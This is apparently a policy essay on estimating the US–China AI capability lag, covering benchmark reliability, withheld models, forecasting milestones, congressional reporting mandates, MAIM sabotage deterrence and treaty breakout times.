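Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, so the choice of tests alone adds about six months to the estimated lag. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it had set up the model.

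Training to the test would explain the pattern. Benchmark questions end up in training data from the internet, and developers can also deliberately train models on similar problems. V4 was weakest relative to the American models on CAISI's unpublished PortBench, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, and CAISI's own set of security challenges. But V4 may equally be worse at these kinds of work. PortBench and the security challenges require a long series of steps in a computer system, whereas the mathematics problems each require only one answer. A tester would need new questions of the same kind as the old ones to distinguish between the two explanations.

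Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 need the same caution. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis's independent ranking placed GPT-5.6 Sol above K3, although Moonshot's results alone would suggest that K3 is the better model.

Tests that have become too easy distort estimates of the lag in another way. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored between 90 and 100 percent on all three mathematics tests, so these tests can no longer separate the best models, but they still count toward the average. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, which makes mathematics a fifth of the score. Weighting the areas by how much a military or a research program depends on them could give quite a different lag.

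A score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. CAISI let each model use the equivalent of a million tokens per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, and it thinks such limits help explain why its SWE-Bench scores are lower than other testers'. A government with a single important target could use a hundred times as much computing and might get better results from the same model.

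Prices can mislead in the same way. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a lower price per token may not make the job cheaper. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. But when CAISI added up the cost of tasks that both models solved, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across seven benchmarks. A low price is also weak evidence that a model is cheap to run, because a company may sell at a loss to win customers.

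Distillation makes it less certain that a benchmark score will predict later capability. A model trained on another's answers may do well on tasks like those it copied and worse on new ones, which is another reason to prefer unpublished tests. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. They consider what would happen if American companies slowed down for safety. If most of the capability is derived, Chinese progress would slow too, and if most of it is homegrown, China would catch up. A six-month lag is compatible with either case, so a forecaster cannot assume that it will persist.

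### Models that companies hold back

All of these measurements compare public models. This became a serious limitation in 2026, when the best American models were no longer always public. Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House's response as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models."

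Counting unreleased models can change the measured gap considerably. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index to K2.6's 54. On that basis, China was less than two months behind. But the commenter points out that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it, and guesses that the true gap was about six months. Estimates of K2.6's lag therefore range from under two months to seven, depending on the index and on whether unreleased models count.

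When American companies hold models back, comparing public releases makes China look closer to the United States than it is. If Chinese companies held models back, the same comparison would make China look further behind than it is. The second error is more dangerous for the US government, which can correct the first by asking American companies what they haven't released.

Chinese developers have so far shown little sign of holding back models for security reasons. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 without visible official scrutiny. But Reuters reported on July 7 that regulators were considering barring future powerful models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help people "weaponize" flaws in software. Fear of such tools in foreign hands may well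 lead his ministry to want one of its own.

ChinaTalk's staff described three scenarios for the first Chinese model to reach Mythos' level and gave odds for each. In the first, the developer releases it to the public. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get it before the public does. In the third, the state keeps the full model secret and the developer publishes a weakened version. Three of the writers gave the secret model a 10 to 20 percent chance, and two of those three thought the staged release most likely. Jordan Schneider, who gave it 65 percent, argues that Beijing's benefits from openness are diffuse, while the harm falls on a security state that does not want to give everyone hacking tools.

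Irene Zhang disagreed and put the probability of the secret model at 45 percent. She pointed to China's first nuclear weapons program, which was so secret that some of its researchers could not discuss it until decades later, and to the hidden industrial cities of Mao's Third Front. She also thought a model is easier to hide than mines and factories, since satellite images cannot show what a data center is computing. The main risk to secrecy is people, because China's top AI researchers form a small circle and many have worked abroad.

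The odds are guesses by four colleagues, but Zhang's argument about hiding is strong. In the third scenario, the public still gets a weakened version of the model. An analyst who tested it would find a respectable Chinese release with unremarkable hacking skills and could easily conclude that China had not reached Mythos' level.

In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. If none is public by then, outsiders will not be able to tell from the releases whether Chinese developers missed the date or the government withheld the model.

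### Motives to reveal, exaggerate and conceal

Releases are good evidence mainly because a company that sells AI has to show it to customers. Chinese developers have gone further and given many models away. According to Egypt Independent, Alibaba alone has released more than 400 open Qwen models, which have been downloaded over a billion times. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, says open release lowers costs and protects against sanctions, since others could keep using products built on the models even if the company were cut off.

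The same commercial pressure encourages exaggeration. Favorable scores attract customers, investors and staff, and a company can get them without lying by picking the right 35 benchmarks. Americans also have reasons to exaggerate Chinese progress. A company that wants tighter export controls, or less regulation at home, benefits if Congress thinks China is close behind, while a company that wants to keep selling chips to China may prefer to argue that the controls have failed. CAISI's parent agency describes it as part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI, which might tempt CAISI to overstate or understate Chinese progress. It chose its tests in advance, which is some protection against this.

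Motives to conceal have been weaker but are growing. A company might keep its best model closed to earn more from it or to stop rivals from distilling it. It might also avoid drawing attention to a strong model trained on smuggled chips. A government has the motive Schneider gives, that a tool for breaking into computer systems is worth more while others lack it. These motives are strongest for the capabilities that worry other governments most, so public releases are better evidence about a rival's chatbots than about its cyberweapons.

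### What a release proves

A public release, with or without the weights, shows the minimum a rival can do but not the maximum. That minimum should be judged by the model's scores on tests its developer could not prepare for, which put V4 at the level of GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.4. Even a careful test can understate what the model can do, because its performance may improve after release as users find better tools and use more compute on each task.

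An analyst estimating the upper limit of a rival's AI capabilities has to allow for the longest time the rival might plausibly withhold a finished model. On Epoch AI's index, the leading American models and the leading Chinese open-weight models each gained about 1.1 points a month in the period before Kimi K2.6. At that rate, a Chinese model six months ahead of the public ones would have scored almost 7 points higher. The best American model on sale when K2.6 was released was 6.1 points ahead of it, so an unreleased Chinese model with that lead would have closed the gap.

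Whether such a model could exist depends partly on how many chips the rival has. With R1, the chip count allowed for a strong Chinese model well before most people believed in one. A chip count would be equally useful for ruling out a model if the rival's chips could not have supplied the compute in the time available.

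## Weapons tests and continuous AI progress as milestones

The milestone in a bomb forecast is usually the country's first nuclear test. Other countries can detect a test from far away and nearly always agree it took place.

The United States learned of the first Soviet test without any help from Moscow. On September 3, 1949, five days after the explosion, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Chemists worked out roughly when the explosion had happened, a panel of scientists reviewed their work, and President Truman announced the result on September 23. (Truman himself had doubts. In January 1953, days after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced the Russians had a working bomb.)

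Like a weapons test, a useful AI milestone would have to be observable from outside the rival country fairly soon after it happened, and two analysts with the same evidence would have to agree that it had happened.

### Bombs that nobody tested

A country can have a bomb without testing one. The United States dropped its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built its six bombs without testing any. Most analysts believe Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but it has never openly tested one. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many government scientists disagreed, and experts still argue about it.

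A test can also leave it unclear what a country has. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called it peaceful, and did not test declared weapons until 1998, so two analysts could date its first bomb 24 years apart. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was clearly a nuclear test, but it yielded less than a kiloton, which left it unclear whether the country had a working weapon.

Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998, so American officials had to judge without a test whether it had one. From 1985, American law made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1990, although by the late 1980s American officials believed that Pakistan could put a bomb together quickly. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and an unassembled bomb arguably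 did not count as a device under the law.

Some states stop just short of building a bomb and may never go further. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and the engineers to use it, but has not tried to build a weapon since the Second World War. An analyst could accurately estimate what Japan is able to do and still forecast a first test that never happens.

### The argument that AI has no such moment

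AI Frontiers argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because its strategic value is continuous. The argument has four premises:

1. A first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, even if the weapon is old and crude.
2. Most technologies do not have this effect. An early machine gun or combustion engine is worth much less than a modern one.
3. AI is like these other technologies, because its usefulness depends on how well it performs and not on whether a country has it at all.
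4. Superintelligence might be an exception, if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. But the concept is ambiguous and unproven, and less advanced AI already has strategic value.

If this is right, there is no day on which a rival "gets" AI in the way that a state gets the bomb.

The premise about nuclear weapons is somewhat overstated, because a state with one untested device and no missile to carry it is in a much weaker position than one with fifty warheads on submarines. AI Frontiers cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence that even a crude bomb matters enormously. The strikes support that claim, but they are also evidence that governments respond to a rival's gradual progress toward a bomb, since Israel and the United States attacked a country that did not have one.

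The premise about AI is stronger. A state with half the uranium needed for a bomb has no bomb, but a model six months behind the leader's can do most of the same work, and Chinese companies already sell such models.

Forecasting is still possible when progress is continuous. Economists forecast when one country's economy will overtake another's, although no distinct event marks that day. A forecaster can likewise pick a point on a scale of AI capability. But the choice is arbitrary, and a government that prepares for the forecast date may find that the rival was already dangerous a year earlier.

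### Thresholds that could still be decisive

A model's abilities can improve smoothly while their effects change suddenly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security experts, gives an example from military planning. Suppose an opponent sets a trap in which an attractive move turns out badly six steps later. A planner who can look only five steps ahead will walk into it. Looking one step further would prevent this, though the same improvement might make no difference in an easier situation.

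They also consider nuclear submarines, which deter an attack only while they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American submarines was first deployed. Even if sensors improved steadily throughout that decade, the submarines would lose much of their value once an enemy could track them reliably.

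Pruet and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI might develop. If capabilities improve gradually as developers add resources, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader's AI program, since it would lose more from a war than from waiting. If capabilities jump, and the first country to reach some level gains a decisive advantage, the country behind has a much stronger reason to attack before that happens. The third possibility is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. They do not predict which will occur, and this caution makes the paper more credible, although OpenAI benefits if governments regard its products as vital to national power.

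Cyberattack is the most plausible near-term threshold. If a model can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, an attacker may be able to get into almost any system. But the level of skill required also depends on the defenders. A rival that matches Anthropic's Mythos a year late, after companies have used similar models to repair their software, will find fewer flaws to exploit. A forecaster therefore cannot define this threshold by testing only the attacker's model.

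The other common candidate is AI that automates AI research, because each model could then help build a better one and a small lead might grow quickly. A simple calculation shows how a steady trend could have a sudden effect. If AI does a share s of the research in almost no time, and people do the rest as slowly as before, the whole effort speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

Automating half of the work of AI research doubles its speed. Automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes when the last few human tasks are automated. Experiments also need chips, which automating research does not supply, so the real acceleration would be smaller, especially for a rival short of compute.

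AI Frontiers is probably right about most uses of AI, but these examples show that its argument does not rule out decisive thresholds in particular areas. Such thresholds are hard to forecast because nobody knows where they lie, and a government might recognize one only after a rival had crossed it.

### Candidate milestones

Four milestones come up most often in discussions of advanced AI. None is as easy to observe in a rival as a nuclear test:

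| Milestone | Who could observe it in a rival | How soon | Would two analysts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | Any state with good seismometers or air filters | Hours to weeks | Nearly always |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Depends on the definition | Unknown | No |
| Benchmark score | Anyone who can use the model | Days after release | On the score, but less on its importance |
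| Length of task completed | Testers with access to the model | Weeks after release | Roughly, if they use the same tasks and success rate |
| Share of research automated | The developer, or a spy inside it | Possibly years | No, even with full access |

AGI is the most popular of these milestones and the least useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol in September 2025. One speaker defined AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by compute. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third meant AI that could "automate the process of automation." A country could build one of these systems well before another.

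Legal definitions of AGI can also leave the threshold unclear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered to the annual defense bill in June, defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains." Its examples include cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. Analysts could disagree about how many domains count as a wide variety, and whether a system has to match an average expert or the best one.

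A benchmark score is much easier to check, at least if the rival has released the model. Pruet and colleagues note that models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time, so a score in one area has been a fair guide to the others. That helps forecasters only while the pattern lasts, and "spiky" AI, which is much better at some tasks than others, would break it. Participants at the Capitol meeting thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. A model's score on a law school entrance exam, for example, is not a reason to fear a rival.

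The length of task a model can complete is closer to what governments care about, because a model that can work alone for weeks could carry out a research project or a long cyber operation. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, popularized the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. The method works on a rival's public models as well as on American ones. However, testers need longer tasks as models improve, and paying experts to spend weeks on each is expensive. Success at software tasks may also be weak evidence of a model's ability to run a laboratory.

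The share of AI research done by AI may be the most important of the four, and it is the hardest to see from outside. Even developers struggle to measure it in their own work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's new code in September. A month earlier, it had estimated that Claude led only 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Either figure could be called AI's share of research, and the 26 percent estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

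Google DeepMind's accounts differ even more. In October, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Something may have changed in between, or the two statements may use different standards. If Google's own staff can give such different impressions, an American analyst has little chance of measuring AI's share of the progress at Alibaba or DeepSeek. The analyst could watch for indirect signs, such as faster releases or more chips reserved for internal use, but both have other explanations.

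### One trend and six dates

Two analysts can agree about all the evidence and still give dates years apart. Suppose that in December 2026 a rival's best model completes tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50 percent success rate. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that models managed only about a fifth of the length if they had to succeed 80 percent of the time. If the trend continues, the time until the rival reaches a milestone is

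t = d·log<sub>2</sub>(H/h)

Here d is the doubling time, H is the task length the milestone requires, and h is the task length the model can complete now. The value of h is eight hours at 50 percent success and 1.6 hours at 80 percent. The rival and its starting point are invented.

| The model can do work that takes a person | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 |
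| One month (167 hours) | July 2029 | November 2030 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | August 2031 | December 2032 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than four and a half years apart, and a headline could reasonably give any of the six as the date when the rival will have AI that works by itself. METR also found faster progress toward the end of the period it studied, with a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, the dates would run from September 2027 to May 2030, a narrower range but still more than two and a half years.

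Definitions affect expert surveys in the same way. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, and their combined answers did not reach a 50 percent chance until 2116. An occupation is presumably a collection of tasks, yet the change of wording moved the date by 69 years.

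Forecasts from 2026 also differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91 percent of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff are probably more optimistic than the institute's panel, but a single Nobel-level discovery is also a far easier milestone than the institute's. These figures don't show how much of the 20-year difference comes from optimism and how much from the choice of milestone.

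### What Congress has asked analysts to estimate

American lawmakers have started to order estimates of rivals' advanced AI, mostly without choosing a milestone. The main provision already in force is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the defense act that became law in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must assess where adversaries' use of AI is heading "across various time horizons," including any pursuit of AGI. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The section does not define AGI, so the committee could comply with the law whether it reported that China was two years away or twenty.

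The committee may not have much time to decide. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. As of June 30, no public document showed that the committee had been set up, although the law does not require the Pentagon to announce this.

Harrigan's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives comes closer to requiring a breakout estimate. It would create a Pentagon team to track China's progress toward AGI continuously, with a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, their suppliers and "assessed capability timelines." The Pentagon would also have to define tiers of AGI, partly so that intelligence agencies know what to look for. Having several tiers is sensible when estimating dates, because China could reach one tier years before the next. In its 2026 submissions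 for the bill, With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, also listed a proposal to add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military.

Other lawmakers want an inventory. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner, would require a yearly report on almost every input to a breakout estimate:

- how many AI chips Chinese companies made in the past year and will probably make in the next
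- China's total computing capacity, with details for its five most capable organizations
- how many restricted American chips have been diverted to China, and how much compute Chinese companies use remotely
- the training compute of the Chinese models most relevant to US security, and where the chips that trained them are
- how far those models can automate AI research, carry out cyberattacks or help with biology, compared with the best American ones

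The bill does not require an estimate of when China will reach any particular capability. That may be wise, since officials can check a count of chips more easily than a predicted date for AGI. An amendment offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also included a version of the reporting requirement. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* describes a similar House bill that would assign the report to the State Department.

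An earlier amendment, offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), called for a study of the best ways to detect advanced AI development in China and the data centers and researchers most important to it. Analysts probably need to know this before they can give a credible date.

Intelligence agencies may soon also have to make such judgments before exports. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), the intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the director of national intelligence to analyze the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses it. The committee calls these analyses "proliferation assessments," a term borrowed from nuclear policy.

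### Forecasting the lag

One way to avoid choosing an absolute date is to forecast a rival's capability lag. This works for any capability that testers can compare, and nobody has to agree on what AGI means. If T is the date on which each side reaches a capability and L is the lag,

T<sub>rival</sub> = T<sub>leader</sub> + L

When American models already have a capability, the lag is all an analyst needs to estimate when Chinese models will have it too. A company deciding how fast to fix its software can use the lag to estimate how long it has before Chinese models can find the flaws that American models already find.

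A lag is much less informative about capabilities that nobody has yet. If an analyst expects American developers to reach some threshold between 2028 and 2034, and Chinese developers to follow four to twelve months later, nearly all the uncertainty about China's date comes from uncertainty about the American date. The lag could also change before then. The new American rule on rented chips might lengthen it, and a theft of model weights could reduce it to almost nothing.

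### Giving probabilities

An analyst can instead give the chance that a rival will reach a milestone by each of several dates, for example 15 percent by the end of 2027, 40 percent by 2029 and 70 percent by 2033. A government that can tolerate little risk can prepare for the earliest date, while one planning a costly program can use the middle of the range. A single date of 2030 would omit the 15 percent chance that the rival reaches the milestone within about a year.

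Forecasters can score such estimates afterward. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who said 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A single score reveals little because unlikely events do happen, so the method needs many forecasts. It also needs a clear milestone, because analysts who disagree about whether the event has happened cannot agree on the score.

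Under a 2015 directive, American intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" to mean 95 to 99 percent. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants to write the directive's analytic standards into law. The directive also separates the probability of an event from the analysts' confidence in their judgment, which depends on the quality of their evidence. This distinction would be useful for AI, where an analyst might think it likely that China will automate most AI research by some date but have low confidence because they have no evidence from inside the companies.

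### Dating several indicators

Analysts can also forecast smaller events that outsiders can observe. The Federation of American Scientists recommends defining advanced AI by what it can do in practice, such as automating much of research or working alone for long periods, and pairing each definition with observable signposts. For China, these might include the release of a model that matches a named American one on unpublished tests, a single data center drawing 500 megawatts, or a leading developer's decision to stop publishing its best models. An analyst can assign each event a date and a probability, and soon check the forecasts against what happened.

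Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that could be part of such a set. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time from a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose until that power is available. Like nuclear breakout time, it starts from a political decision and measures what a state could do afterward. It would also distinguish a country with many scattered chips from one that can quickly bring them together, though outsiders would have to estimate it without observing an actual mobilization order.

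Separate indicators are most useful when they disagree. In August 1964 new satellite photographs convinced American analysts that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. Other evidence suggested that China would not have enough fissile material for a test for some time. The analysts reported both findings, said they could not be very confident, and concluded that on balance the test would come after the end of the year. China tested on October 16. This would have surprised anyone who had read only the conclusion, but the finding about the site showed that a test that autumn was possible.

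## Using the estimates in deterrence, treaties and export controls

American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear plants before its first nuclear test. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let the test happen. American intelligence would have been a poor guide for an attack, because analysts had misjudged which plant would supply the bomb's material.

Governments could use estimates of a rival's AI capabilities to decide when to sabotage a project, how strictly to enforce a treaty, or which chips to sell. An error that does little harm in a decision about chip sales could start a war if it leads a government to sabotage a rival's project.

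### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project. It would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would have little reason to try for dominance.

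A state can retaliate for a nuclear attack that it failed to predict, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The threat works only if

B > D + A

B is the rival's breakout time, D is how long others take to notice that the breakout has started, and A is how long they need to decide on and carry out an attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, so D and A together would have to be shorter than that.

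### Whether anyone would see it coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. They would mostly watch chips, compute and data centers, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much. Arnold gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example, but it is not the best one, because China's known chips were more than enough to train it.

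Arnold's other points are harder to answer. Progress may come in bursts too short for an intelligence agency to confirm. At least a dozen American developers work on leading models, some at several sites. Spies who can tell how close a rival is may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft. The rival might also spread false information to appear further behind than it is.

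Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed breakthroughs. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was surging ahead. A calculation with invented numbers shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a dash for superintelligence. The warning signs appear in 80 percent of years with a dash and 10 percent of years without one. When they appear, the chance that the dash is real is

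0.05·0.8/(0.05·0.8 + 0.95·0.1) ≈ 0.30

About seven alarms in ten are false. Detecting every real dash would raise the share of true alarms only to 34 percent, while cutting false alarms to 1 percent of years without a dash would raise it to 81 percent. A government that plans to attack in response to an alarm should therefore put much of its effort into ruling out innocent explanations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, objects to using automated AI research as the red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this capability comes so late that a rival crossing the line would be very close to a decisive advantage. The rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Improving a model for ordinary programming, for example, also makes it better at AI research.

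*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state could not make the threat credible without the information that inspections would provide. It also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

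Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls the underlying problem "threshold observability." American planes could collect dust from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but superintelligence would leave nothing similar. Some senior officials doubted even that evidence until they saw more. Rehman expects governments to recognize superintelligence gradually, perhaps some time after it exists.

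CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) raises a related concern. It divides competition over AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. Sabotage would have to happen no later than the second phase, but CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe a distinct moment when AGI arrives.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years, which leaves time to respond. They also think deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Sabotage might also be worthwhile even if it didn't stop a determined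 rival, because the rival would have to spend resources protecting its project.

MAIM did not create the visibility problem, but relying on MAIM makes the problem more dangerous, because a bad estimate could lead a government to bomb a data center. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weak. Even if nobody had said beforehand how large a power grid failure would bring retaliation, everyone would notice the failure, whereas other countries might not notice that a rival had automated its AI research.

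MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Governments can observe both more easily, though forbidding them would delay many of AI's benefits. An analyst would then have to judge only whether a rival was building a large data center, not how close its models were to superintelligence.

### Breakout from a treaty

A treaty that caps training compute creates a breakout time of its own: the time between a state's decision to break the cap and the completion of a forbidden model. How long this takes depends mainly on what the treaty lets the state keep. Suppose the state wants to do the illustrative training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which takes 29 days on 500,000 H100-equivalents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a leading data center so far at about four months, and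 the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale at 12 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a state without chips or a chip industry might need a decade or more to build what it needs. Adding the training time gives three very different answers:

| What the state has when it defects | What it must do | Rough breakout time |
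|---|---|---|
| Data centers full of chips | Train the model | 1 month |
| Chips, but no large data center | Build one, then train | 5 to 13 months |
| No chips and no chip industry | Build the whole supply chain, then train | A decade or more |

The draft treaty leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep running today's models. Its drafters acknowledge that this may make breakout time too short, and rely on inspections and enforcement to compensate. They think governments could eventually resort to disrupting a forbidden project, as under MAIM. But the treaty would give inspectors a right of access, which states would have to obtain through threats under MAIM.

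A state may also leave a treaty openly, as many treaties allow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. If an AI treaty required four months' notice, the other parties could just about build a data center in that time, provided they had the chips and matched the fastest construction so far. Four months would not be unusual, since it is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

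As methods improve, a forbidden model takes less compute and breakout time gets shorter. If this happened steadily, inspectors could tighten the cap on a schedule. The draft treaty is more concerned with sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would cut the 29-day run to four days, perhaps without warning. This is one reason the draft restricts research. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programs to be useful.

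Gan calculates how much inspection a treaty needs as breakout time shrinks. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other side has w months in which a discovery would still be useful, the chance of catching the project in time is

1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

In Gan's illustrative example, the window w is 12 months at the start of a pause, and a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. This threshold is low because a cheat who is caught ends up in an ordinary race, which both sides would rather avoid. If analysts overestimated the window and it was really six months, the same inspections would catch a cheat only 17 percent of the time. A government that wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would need six times as much inspection as deterrence requires.

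The window also shrinks during the pause, because both sides keep adding chips. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. In Gan's main example, both countries would find the agreement worthwhile for about 19 months, but for only 11 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. An analyst who got the growth rate wrong could therefore misjudge how long the agreement would last, even with a perfect count of today's chips.

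Anything that slows the follower lengthens breakout time. If the follower learned from the leader at half the rate, it would need almost 15 months to catch up instead of 12. Breakout time is shorter when the rivals are more equal. A follower that was six months behind, had as much compute as the leader, and relied only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months.

Baker finds some grounds for optimism in nuclear treaties. The strongest systems for inspecting American and Russian arsenals, detecting nuclear tests and verifying nonproliferation have had no known major failures. Weaker systems missed some secret weapons programs, but the states running them gave them up or were caught before any produced a bomb. But governments had years to recover from their failure to detect Iraq's program, and an AI treaty with a one-month breakout time would not give them that long.

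Inspections could start small. The international inspection system for nuclear materials began with research reactors and expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker recommends a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly, along with ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. But a weak system can encourage cheating, because states that expect others to cheat have more reason to cheat first.

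For a treaty, analysts should estimate the shortest plausible breakout time, as they do for uranium. This may lead governments to pay for more inspection than they need, which is usually tolerable. But if the estimate is so short that no acceptable inspection could detect a breakout in time, the parties would have to give up some of their data centers or chips, or do without the treaty.

### Whether export controls can buy a year or two

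In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if China lost access to smuggled and rented chips and American companies stopped it from distilling their models. Anthropic estimated that the lead at the time was several months or more. It cited a study that found stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

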